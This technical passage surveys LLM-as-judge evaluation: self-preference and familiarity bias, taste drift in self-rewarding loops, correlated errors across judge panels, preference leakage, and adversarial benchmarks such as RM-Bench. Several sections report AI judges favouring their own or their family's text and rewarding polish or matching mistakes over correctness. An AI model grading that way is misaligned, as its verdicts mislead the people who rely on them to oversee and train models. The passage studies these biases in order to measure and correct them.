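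Yang, Hu and colleagues then subtract a baseline computed from pairs that other models wrote. They say this removes general preferences for length or style, but it can't, because the baseline depends only on how consistent the judge is. It includes each pair twice, once with each answer as the target, so a consistent verdict always counts as one success in two tries, whichever answer the judge prefers. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. LongCat-Flash-Chat's baseline of 0.434 means only that it was consistent on about 87% of these pairs. If it likes long answers and also writes them, that preference is still part of its bias score of 0.307.

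Whether the judge is responding to authorship or to style matters little for detecting taste drift, since drift includes a growing preference for answers that merely resemble the judge's own. But a team that wants to fix the drift needs to know which it is, because hiding the author's name won't help if the judge prefers the style.

### Perplexity and familiar text

A text's perplexity depends on the probabilities that a model gives to its tokens, the small pieces in which models read text. For a text of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$,

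$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025, first released in 2024), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri tested whether judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to the judge. They used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers. For each judge, they grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and people chose the first answer. Four of the six judges whose perplexities they could measure favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people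 did. For those four, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. On this evidence, self-preference is largely a side effect of liking familiar text, since a model's own text is usually familiar to it.

The six judges were small early chat models such as Vicuna and Koala. GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference in the study, but its perplexities weren't available. It chose its own answer in 58% of the pairs where people preferred the other one. Wataoka and colleagues later found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured predictable text more than people did. They couldn't repeat the comparison between a judge's own answers and others' for these models, because the conversations included no answers from them.

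Later tests suggest that familiarity explains only part of self-preference. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to judges from four model families, none of which graded its own text. Answers from a judge's own family were more predictable, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for other families. When they added predictability to their regression, the same-family effect shrank by 61% but remained statistically significant. This doesn't show that predictability caused 61% of the effect, because something else might make an answer both easier to predict and better in the judge's view.

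When Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked only at the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable, self-preference remained. On a ratio where 1 means none, it was 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health questions. Chae and colleagues point out that familiarity can't explain why an authorship label changes the score of an identical answer. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found that five older models favored model-written text but showed no detectable preference for their own.

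### A control in the same style hides the taste

If familiarity matters, the measured excess depends heavily on the style of the control answer. Suppose a judge gives 15 extra points of support to any answer in its own style, and another 3 if it wrote the answer itself. The excess is 18 points against a control in a different style, but only 3 against a control in the same style, because both answers get the style bonus and the subtraction removes it. A test with same-style controls would therefore show no change if training had raised the style bonus from 5 points to 15.

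In self-training, an earlier checkpoint is the most convenient source of control answers because it has answered the same questions and has similar ability. It also writes in nearly the same style, so it is a poor control for taste drift. Roytburg and colleagues found that leaving out controls from the judge's own provider changed the average excess by only 0.3 points, but they tested released models, not successive checkpoints from one loop. A team can run the test with two sets of controls, one from an earlier checkpoint and one from unrelated models. If the excess grows only against the unrelated models, the judge has probably developed a stronger taste for the style it shares with the earlier checkpoint, not for its own authorship.

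Rewriting gives a more direct test, because it can change the style of an answer while keeping its content. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five judges compare answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each answer gave an option and the reasoning for it. When the judge's own option was wrong, another model replaced two words in the judge's reasoning with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose the rival's right answer more often.

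The edits could have had this effect by making the answer worse. To check, Mahbub and Feng gave the same edited answers to judges that hadn't written them. The edits changed those verdicts much less, and people who compared 500 examples rated the two versions as equally good. The team also restyled program code, which is a cleaner control because tests can confirm that the new version behaves like the old one. Restyling again made the judges more accurate on pairs where their own code was wrong.

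A more thorough rewrite had the opposite effect. When the judge paraphrased the rival's answer in its own style, it favoured its own wrong answers more than before. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the styles match, the judge chooses the conclusion it agrees with. That explains why the favouritism didn't disappear, but not why it grew, since the judge held the same belief before the paraphrase. The judge may have weakened the rival's reasoning while paraphrasing an argument it disagreed with. It is safer to have an unrelated model do the paraphrasing, then have people check a sample for lost content.

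To put style and belief in conflict, Mahbub and Feng also swapped the reasoning. One answer combined the judge's option with the rival's reasoning, and the other combined the rival's option with reasoning the judge had written for it. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the rival's correct option when it came with their own reasoning. The two weaker judges became less accurate, as if the rival's reasoning had strengthened their belief in their original option. So style can outweigh a judge's belief about the answer, at least in stronger models.

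Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style. The DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B without chat training fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. The 70B version's score fell from 3.3 to 1.4, a change too small to distinguish from noise. More than a third of the small model's score remained after the rewrite, though some of that may be due to poor judging.

To compare two checkpoints, a team can have both grade the original pairs and the restyled ones. If $U$ is the unearned rate on the original pairs and $U_r$ is the rate on the restyled pairs, then $U-U_r$ estimates how much of the unearned rate depends on style. Suppose this difference is 45 − 41 = 4 points for the old checkpoint and 50 − 36 = 14 for the new one. The unearned rate on the original pairs has risen by 5 points, but the part that depends on style has risen by 10. On the restyled pairs, the new checkpoint's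 unearned rate is 5 points lower, so the checkpoint has both improved and drifted.

### When familiarity is a useful signal

A liking for familiar text can help a judge grade correctly, because a model that has learned something about a subject may assign a higher probability to a correct answer than to a wrong one. Some training methods rely on this. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model, and cites experiments in which this reward did better than trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

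Suppose that on 70% of questions, a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. On the other 30%, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 37%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, overall accuracy rises to 70% without any outside information. On the 30% of questions where that answer is wrong, accuracy falls from 30% to zero.

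The theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* concerns this sharpening. It limits the share of questions on which the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. After $T$ rounds with $n$ sampled pairs in each, that share is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{cn}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{cn})^{T-1}}}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite answer on any question in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up. The term $\kappa_0$ is the average, for the starting model, of one divided by the probability of its favourite answer, which is large when that model is unsure. The result requires $c$ and $\gamma$ to be above zero. It also requires that training can reach the ideal outcome of each update, and that a regularisation setting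 is small enough to let each round change the model a lot.

A single round can fail badly when the starting model is unsure. Fu and colleagues prove that its worst-case failure rate is at least on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, ignoring a factor for the size of the model class. With more rounds, the $\kappa_0$ term in the bound shrinks exponentially, which they say is why self-rewarding recovers from a poor start. But they define $c$ to cover the starting model too, so $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$, and the term that shrinks is never larger than the one that stays. By this formula, extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

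The bound is also of little use for long answers. If each token in a 200-token favourite answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. The bound would then need roughly a billion sampled pairs per round to be useful. It works better for short answers, such as a choice between four options.

More importantly for a judge, the theory guarantees confidence but not correctness, so a model that becomes certain of a wrong answer still counts as a success. Whether sharpening helps depends on how often the model's preferred answer was right to begin with, and measuring that requires gold labels.

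A team can therefore test how a judge uses familiarity the same way it tests self-preference. It takes gold-labelled pairs written entirely by other models and measures how familiar each answer is by its perplexity under one fixed checkpoint. Then it counts how often each judge picks the more familiar answer when that answer is better and when it is worse. A judge that has learned to use familiarity as evidence should pick the familiar answer more often when it is better, but not when it is worse. If both rates rise together, the judge has just developed a stronger preference for familiar text.

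### Whether repeated training strengthens a trait

A slight taste would matter less if self-training didn't strengthen it. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits grow when models train on their own output over several rounds. ("Idempotent" means that repeating a step changes nothing further.) They gave small open-weight models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or distrust of people, and trained each new model on text from the one before. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's score.

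When each round started again from the original model and trained it to imitate text from the previous round's model, traits mostly persisted or faded. Only 12 of the 270 runs that trained on documents amplified a trait. With chat answers, amplification was rare and fragile. In one case, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples but almost vanished with 26. Roe and colleagues repeated the run that had amplified it ten times from the same first model with new random seeds, and the trait didn't grow in any of them. The strongest amplification often ruined the text, and some models ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

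Direct preference optimisation, by contrast, made traits grow reliably across a wide range of settings. Each round treated the latest model's answers as chosen and the original model's as rejected, then continued training from the latest checkpoint. The text usually stayed coherent, although sentences became shorter. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. With a constant learning rate and a large training set, the trait still grew, but it stopped growing after the second round.

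The self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues also uses direct preference optimisation and continues from the latest checkpoint, so it resembles the setup in which traits grew. But in that loop both answers in a pair come from the same checkpoint, so training reinforces a trait only if the judge tends to prefer answers that show it. Roe and colleagues measured how models write, not how they grade, and used just 12 questions per trait. Their results make drift more plausible in a loop that never restarts, but they don't show that a judge's taste will grow in one.

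A team can test this on its own loop by training the original model on the latest round's preference pairs, then having this restarted judge and the loop's latest judge grade the same original and restyled pairs. If the restarted judge is as accurate and depends less on style, restarting each round is probably the better way to train.

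## Agreement between different judges

Comparing a new checkpoint's verdicts with those of other model judges takes less time and money than collecting gold labels. If agreement rises, the judges may all be getting closer to the truth, or they may be converging on a shared taste. The Meta-Rewarding paper's figures for agreement with GPT-4 are consistent with either explanation.

Suppose two judges compare the same 1,000 pairs of answers and give the same verdict on 900 of them. Either of these cases could produce that figure:

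| Two judges, 1,000 pairs (invented numbers) | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Agreement | Agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each right on 947, independent mistakes | 897 | 100 | 3 | 90% | 0.3% |
| Each right on 800, shared mistakes | 750 | 100 | 150 | 90% | 16.7% |

When there are only two possible answers, two judges that are both wrong must have picked the same one, so their shared mistakes count as agreement. Kappa doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since it is 0.80 in both rows if each judge picks the first answer half the time.

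The error correlation does separate them. A tester writes 1 for each wrong verdict and 0 for each right one, then correlates the two judges' lists. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the judges' error rates and $w_{AB}$ is the share of pairs that both get wrong, then

$$\rho = \frac{w_{AB}-w_A w_B}{\sqrt{w_A(1-w_A)\,w_B(1-w_B)}}$$

This is about 0 in the first row and (0.15 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.69 in the second. The calculation needs gold labels to identify which of the 900 agreed verdicts are wrong. Agreement between judges is therefore good evidence of accuracy only when gold labels have shown that the judges' mistakes are close to independent.

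### How many votes nine judges are worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common verdict served as the gold label.

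The mean error correlation across the 36 pairs of judges was 0.391. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent and each judge had an error rate of about a third, fewer than one such item would be expected. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong answer.

Some of those mistakes are arguable. Kohli drew a third of the items from those that people disagreed about most, and 36 of the 51 came from that third. But the judges' mistakes overlapped on clear items too. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the mean correlation was still about 0.30.

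To see what this correlation costs, suppose a panel averages the votes of $k$ judges. Each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$. The average combines $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, so its variance is

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\rho\right]$$

With $n$ independent judges the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

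$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For the nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. Five judges with the same correlation give 1.95, and adding more could never raise the result above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items. In Kohli's simulation, independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but a team would need gold labels to identify that judge. Asking the judges to reason step by step made matters slightly worse, raising the mean correlation to 0.456.

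A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses judges to check labels for e-commerce data, estimates that 21 combinations of model and prompt gave only about 2.6 effective votes. Even so, the panel was more accurate than any of its members.

### Overlap beyond what accuracy predicts

Accurate judges agree often simply because they are usually right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure that allows for this, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It starts from the observed agreement, averaged over questions:

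$$c_{\text{obs}}=\text{average of }\sum_{o}p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Here $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$. Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and let $m$ be the number of options. Independent models with the same accuracy would agree at a rate of

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\times\text{average of }\frac{1}{m-1}$$

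and the measure is

$$\text{CAPA}=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If each verdict is counted as certain, $c_{\text{exp}}$ for the two judges with shared mistakes in the table above is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. CAPA is then (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.69, the same as their error correlation. The two measures differ when there are more than two options, because CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

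Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team controlled for the models' true accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

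*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when a judge marks answers against its own. The judge marks a weaker model correct when it makes the same mistake as the judge, and marks a stronger model wrong when it correctly answers a question the judge missed. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both missed a four-option question chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often than others, but models from different companies could also share them. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

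Both teams also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues saw this among 130 models, even when comparing only models from different developers. Errors in the answer key could explain part of it, since two models that correctly answer a mislabelled question seem to share a mistake. Still, the same update can improve a judge and make it less independent of other judges, so anyone using the judge should measure the error correlation again after each change.

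*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether a judge with a different design makes different mistakes. It compared Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no text, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The test used Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings. The other three judges repeated Jev's wrong rating in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If the judges made mistakes independently, the expected figure would be about 50.3%, allowing for how often each judge gave that wrong rating on similar items.

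Some of these may not be real errors. Human raters had disagreed on most of the items, and they may have followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions. But the overlap was large enough that Rao and Callison-Burch gained little from combining the judges. When Jev passed its uncertain cases to one of these three, accuracy was at most 2.7 points higher than that of the best single judge, even with the cut-off for uncertainty chosen after the results were known.

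### Agreement that people don't share

On open-ended tasks, a team can compare three correlations: between two judges, between a judge and a person, and between two people. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, did this with five judges and three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages:

| Quality rated | Judge with judge | Judge with person | Person with person |
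|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

If judges and people were all responding to the same quality, and their remaining errors were independent, agreement between judges and people would be the geometric mean of agreement among judges and agreement among people. For linguistic acceptability that would be √(0.356 × 0.357), or about 0.36, well above the observed 0.207. The judges must therefore share something that people don't, or miss something that people share. The gap is smaller for task quality, which has requirements that a rater can check, with an expected figure of 0.50 and an observed figure of 0.418.

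Averaging more judges brought their scores closer to the human ratings. On task quality, the average of two judges was already closer to those ratings than another person's score was. On the other two qualities, Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that the average of even an unlimited number of such judges would be slightly less close than one person's score.

A team can also raise agreement between judges without raising their agreement with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used five judges from three providers to test a method that finds the rubric clauses the judges disagree about most and rewrites them, without using human labels. On a set of news summaries, this raised agreement between the judges more than rewriting randomly chosen clauses did, but the gain did not carry over to agreement with experts. On two other datasets, the method had no clear effect.

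### Where a shared taste comes from

Judges from the same model family can share biases because they often share training data and methods. Awuni and colleagues found that Qwen, Yi, Llama and Gemma judges all favored their own family, Llama by 3.4 percentage points and Gemma by 8.4. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not reduce the effect. When one judge on a panel came from the same family as one of the answering models, 18.5% of the pairwise results differed from those of a balanced panel.

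Family bias varies between studies. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found none in Llama or Mistral judges, and Mukherjee and colleagues found none in the two families they could test. A team should therefore measure family bias in its own judges.

Training data can also pass on a taste. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small model (the "students") on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B (the "teachers"), then had the teachers judge the students. For each pair of students, they calculated the percentage by which each student's win rate from its own teacher exceeded the average of its win rates from the two teachers. The pair's leakage score is the mean of the two percentages. If the students are evenly matched, a score of 23.6% means that each teacher gives its own student about 62% of the wins.

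| How the judge is related to the writer of the training data | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3 |
| Same family, same series | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

*Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged over two benchmarks.*

The second row shows that a taste can pass through an intermediate model at almost full strength. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, and much of the effect came from style. In a later run, rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered one score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

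When GPT-4o was paired with Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero. That could mean neither favoured its own student, but two teachers with the same taste would also score zero, because the score only measures how much they differ.

The self-rewarding loop has the closest relationship between judge and student, since they are the same model. But it trains on preferences, and Li and colleagues found less leakage when the teacher only chose between the student's answers (5.2%) than when the student imitated the teacher's answers (23.6%). They measured the 5.2% after a single round, so leakage could be higher in a loop that runs for several.

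Leakage can also work in the other direction, when a judge trains on text from the model it will grade, and it can connect two judges. Perplexity's Decider, the second non-writing judge that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, trained partly on labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a sibling of GPT-5.6 Luna. Agreement between Decider and Luna is therefore weaker evidence than their different makers and designs would suggest.

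### Checking a new judge against a panel

A team should choose outside judges from families unrelated to the tested judge and to the answering models, and find out what it can about their training data. Including one judge from the tested judge's own family provides a useful comparison. The outside judges' versions have to stay fixed, or changes in those judges will affect the results.

Using judges from different model families can reduce shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *SynthAVE*, the mean error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In Kohli's panel the difference was only about 0.05, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

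At every checkpoint, the team then measures accuracy and error correlation on the same gold-labelled pairs. Suppose the two outside judges are each right on 80% of them:

| Checkpoint (invented numbers) | Right (%) | Agreement with own-family judge (%) | Agreement with unrelated judge (%) | Error correlation, own family | Error correlation, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
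| Improved | 85 | 79 | 79 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Drifted toward a taste all three share | 75 | 79 | 79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Drifted toward its family's taste | 75 | 85 | 75 | 0.58 | 0.29 |

Agreement alone can't distinguish the second checkpoint from the third. The gold labels show that one made fewer mistakes, while the other made just as many but shared more of them with the outside judges. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilized with about 200 to 300 items. Even with 300 items, the error correlation between two judges has a standard error of about 0.06, so a rise of less than 0.1 may be noise.

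The last checkpoint agrees more than before with the other judge from its own family, but not with the unrelated judge. This points to a family taste, because an improving judge should usually agree more with any competent judge. But the pattern could also appear if the family's other judge is more accurate than the unrelated one. If mistakes are independent, a judge whose accuracy rises from 70% to 80% gains 8 percentage points of agreement with a judge that is 90% accurate, but only 2 with one that is 60% accurate. The team can use the gold labels to check whether the new agreement is mostly on correct verdicts, which would mean the judge has improved, or mostly on wrong ones, which would mean it has drifted.

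The team should also check which model family wrote each answer in those pairs. If the two related judges now agree more only when one answer comes from their own family, they are probably favouring that family's writing. If they also agree more on pairs written entirely by other families, they may have developed a more general bias, such as favouring long answers.

Outside judges can also grade the answering model's progress, and rotating them keeps one judge's taste from deciding the result. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, assign judges in turn, so that each grades an equal share of the answers. Some judges are harsher than others, but over a full cycle these differences from the panel's average cancel out. If judges are picked at random for $B$ answers to each of $n$ questions, the variance of the mean score, apart from differences between questions, is

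$$\frac{\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_\gamma^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nB}$$

where the three terms come from variation between a model's answers, differences between judges, and remaining noise. Rotation removes the middle term. For one small Qwen model the three values were 0.266, 0.947 and 1.486, so rotation cut this variance by 35%.

Five models graded one another in the experiment, with five verdicts per question. The top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51.3% of trials with a single judge and 20.0% when judges rotated. Qwen's results show the danger of using one judge, since it tied for first in its own grading but the panel ranked it last.

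To compare two checkpoints, the team should have the same judge grade both answers to a question. Rotating judges won't remove a taste that the whole panel shares, because rotation only cancels differences between judges. Zhu and colleagues measured success by how closely each method matched the full panel, so their results don't show whether the panel was right.

The team should then have people review the answers on which the judges disagree, because these tend to be the hard cases. In *CulturalRiddles*, human raters disagreed on 27% of the answers that divided two judges, 8.4 times the rate for answers on which the judges agreed. But the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and reviewing only the disagreements would miss those.

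How many errors people miss by reviewing only disputed items depends on the panel. In Kohli's main test, the judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items. People would have found about 251 of the panel's 280 wrong verdicts, but only by reviewing all 681. With the two judges in this section's first table, people would review 100 disputed pairs and miss 3 wrong verdicts if the judges' mistakes were independent. If the mistakes were shared, people would review the same number of pairs and miss 150.

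People should therefore also label a random sample of the pairs the judges agree on. In a sample of 200, they would expect to find about one error in the first case and 33 in the second.

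## Adversarial pairs and calibration

In an ordinary sample of answers, the better answer is often the more polished one, so a judge can score well by rewarding polish. Even a large random sample may contain few pairs in which the more attractive answer is the worse one, so testers build such pairs, called adversarial pairs.

### An adversarial pair and its mirror

To test for taste drift, the attractive answer should be in the judge's own style. A team can build the pairs like this:

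1. Take a question with a known answer, and collect one right and one wrong answer from models other than the judge.
2. Have an unrelated model write two versions of each, one plain and one in the style of the judge's recent answers.
3. Check that the right versions are still right and the wrong ones still wrong. The styled versions should also have lower perplexity under the judge.
4. Pair the styled wrong answer with the plain right one. This is the adversarial pair.
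5. Pair the styled right answer with the plain wrong one. This is the mirror pair, in which style and quality agree.

Without the mirror pairs, a judge can look better because its taste has changed. A judge that always picks the plainer answer gets every adversarial pair right and every mirror pair wrong. In a milder case, the old checkpoint gets 60% of the adversarial pairs and 80% of the mirror pairs right, and the new one gets 80% and 60%. The adversarial pairs alone show a 20-point gain, but the new checkpoint has only switched from favoring polished answers to favoring plain ones by the same amount.

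The earlier measures of discrimination and leaning work here too, with "styled" in place of "own". If $M$ is accuracy on the mirror pairs and $A$ is accuracy on the adversarial ones, then

$$d' = z(M)+z(A), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(M)-z(A)]$$

A negative $c$ means the judge leans toward the styled answer. In the example, $d'$ is 1.09 for both checkpoints, while $c$ moves from −0.29 to +0.29.

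### LLMBar and the danger of filtering

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, an early set of adversarial pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. For the largest group of pairs, the researchers matched each instruction with a similar one that asked for something different. The correct answer was a weak model's response to the first instruction, and the attractive wrong answer was a stronger writer's response to the second.

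The researchers had ChatGPT judge each candidate pair with four prompts and in both orders, dropped the pairs it mostly got right, and checked the rest by hand. This left 319 adversarial pairs, and they added 100 ordinary ones. Two experts agreed on 95% of a sample of the adversarial pairs. GPT-4 judged 73.1% of the adversarial pairs correctly with a simple prompt and 82.8% with the best one. Two reward models of the time scored 31.1% and 38.0%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they must have been favoring the wrong answer because of its surface appeal.

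These scores are now out of date, but the filtering step can still mislead anyone comparing checkpoints. Suppose two checkpoints are each right on 70% of pairs and make independent mistakes. If the team keeps only the pairs that the old checkpoint gets wrong, the old one scores 0% on them and the new one 70%, although neither is better. Any filtering should use a judge that isn't part of the comparison.

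LLMBar also has no mirror pairs, which are pairs built so that the better answer is the more polished one. A judge that had merely learned to distrust polish would do well on the adversarial set, and the ordinary pairs wouldn't reliably expose it.

### RM-Bench's three levels

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes both kinds of pair. It has 1,327 questions about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. For general knowledge, the team prompted it to insert factual errors, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, the team sampled several answers and used known solutions or test programs to find a right one and a wrong one.

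GPT-4o then produced three versions of every answer: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each right version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons per question, which fall into three levels:

- **Easy:** the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
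- **Hard:** the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

The table gives RM-Bench accuracy for several reward models and other judges. The last two columns are calculated from the easy and hard figures and are approximate because those figures average over different subjects.

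| Judge | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 1.14 | −0.66 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 0.70 | +0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.96 | −0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 0.80 | −0.23 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, before self-training | 97.40 | 95.35 | 85.08 | 2.98 | −0.45 |
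| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, after self-training | 96.66 | 95.36 | 89.85 | 3.11 | −0.28 |

SOLAR had the highest hard accuracy of the 20 best models that Liu and colleagues listed, 23 points above Skywork's. But its accuracy was 7 points below Skywork's when the styles matched. SOLAR did well on hard pairs because it tended to rate plainer answers higher, not because it was better at finding errors.

The two Gemma rows come from an attempt to remove style bias. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's performance on easy, normal and hard comparisons, then reweighted the pairs to make the model better on hard comparisons and worse on easy ones. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, easy accuracy fell by 14.0, and normal accuracy fell by 1.5. A team that tracked only hard pairs would have reported a large improvement, even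 though overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

A more detailed version of the method set separate targets for each subject. Hard accuracy rose by 10.2 points, easy accuracy fell by 5.6, and overall accuracy rose by 1.7. The calculated $d'$ rose only from 0.96 to 0.98, so nearly all of that gain came from a weaker leaning. Both versions used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so it was no longer a held-out test. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the simpler version and 4.3 with the more detailed one.

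RM-Bench uses answers written by GPT-4o to test whether a judge favors length and formatting. A judge that has come to prefer its own model's phrasing could still pass, so a team looking for taste drift also has to build pairs in the judge's own style. The team should also limit the difference in length within each pair. In RM-Bench's general-knowledge questions, the short right answers average 40 tokens and the longest wrong ones average 489, so a judge may reasonably give some credit for the extra detail.

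### A judge trained on pairs with known origins

The last two rows of the table are from *J-Zero*, an August 2026 self-training method that tries to keep the judge's taste out of its own training data. One model, the Challenger, writes difficult tasks, another, the Solver, answers them, and a reward model acts as judge. All three keep training. Unlike in the self-rewarding loop, the way the answers were produced decides which one becomes the chosen answer, using two kinds of pair:

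- **Role pairs** prefer the Solver's answer to the Challenger's, because only the Solver has trained to answer tasks.
- **Amplification pairs** compare two ways of producing an answer. The Challenger splits a task into smaller ones, the Solver answers each, and the Challenger combines the results. The pair prefers this combined answer to one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

During self-training, the judge's hard accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85%, while its easy accuracy fell from 97.40% to 96.66%. An easy score near 97% on this benchmark has a standard error of roughly half a point, about the size of the fall, so the judge appears to have lost almost no easy accuracy.

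Accuracy near 100% has little room to move, so raw percentage-point changes are misleading. If the judge's discrimination had stayed at 2.98 and only its leaning had changed, from −0.45 to −0.28, hard accuracy would have risen to 88.7% and easy accuracy would have fallen to 96.2%. The change in leaning therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the gain on hard pairs. Normal accuracy, which doesn't depend on a preference for style, rose by only 0.01 points. So the judge mainly came to favor style less, with little sign that it got better at finding errors. This is still an improvement, because its preference for style had been causing wrong verdicts.

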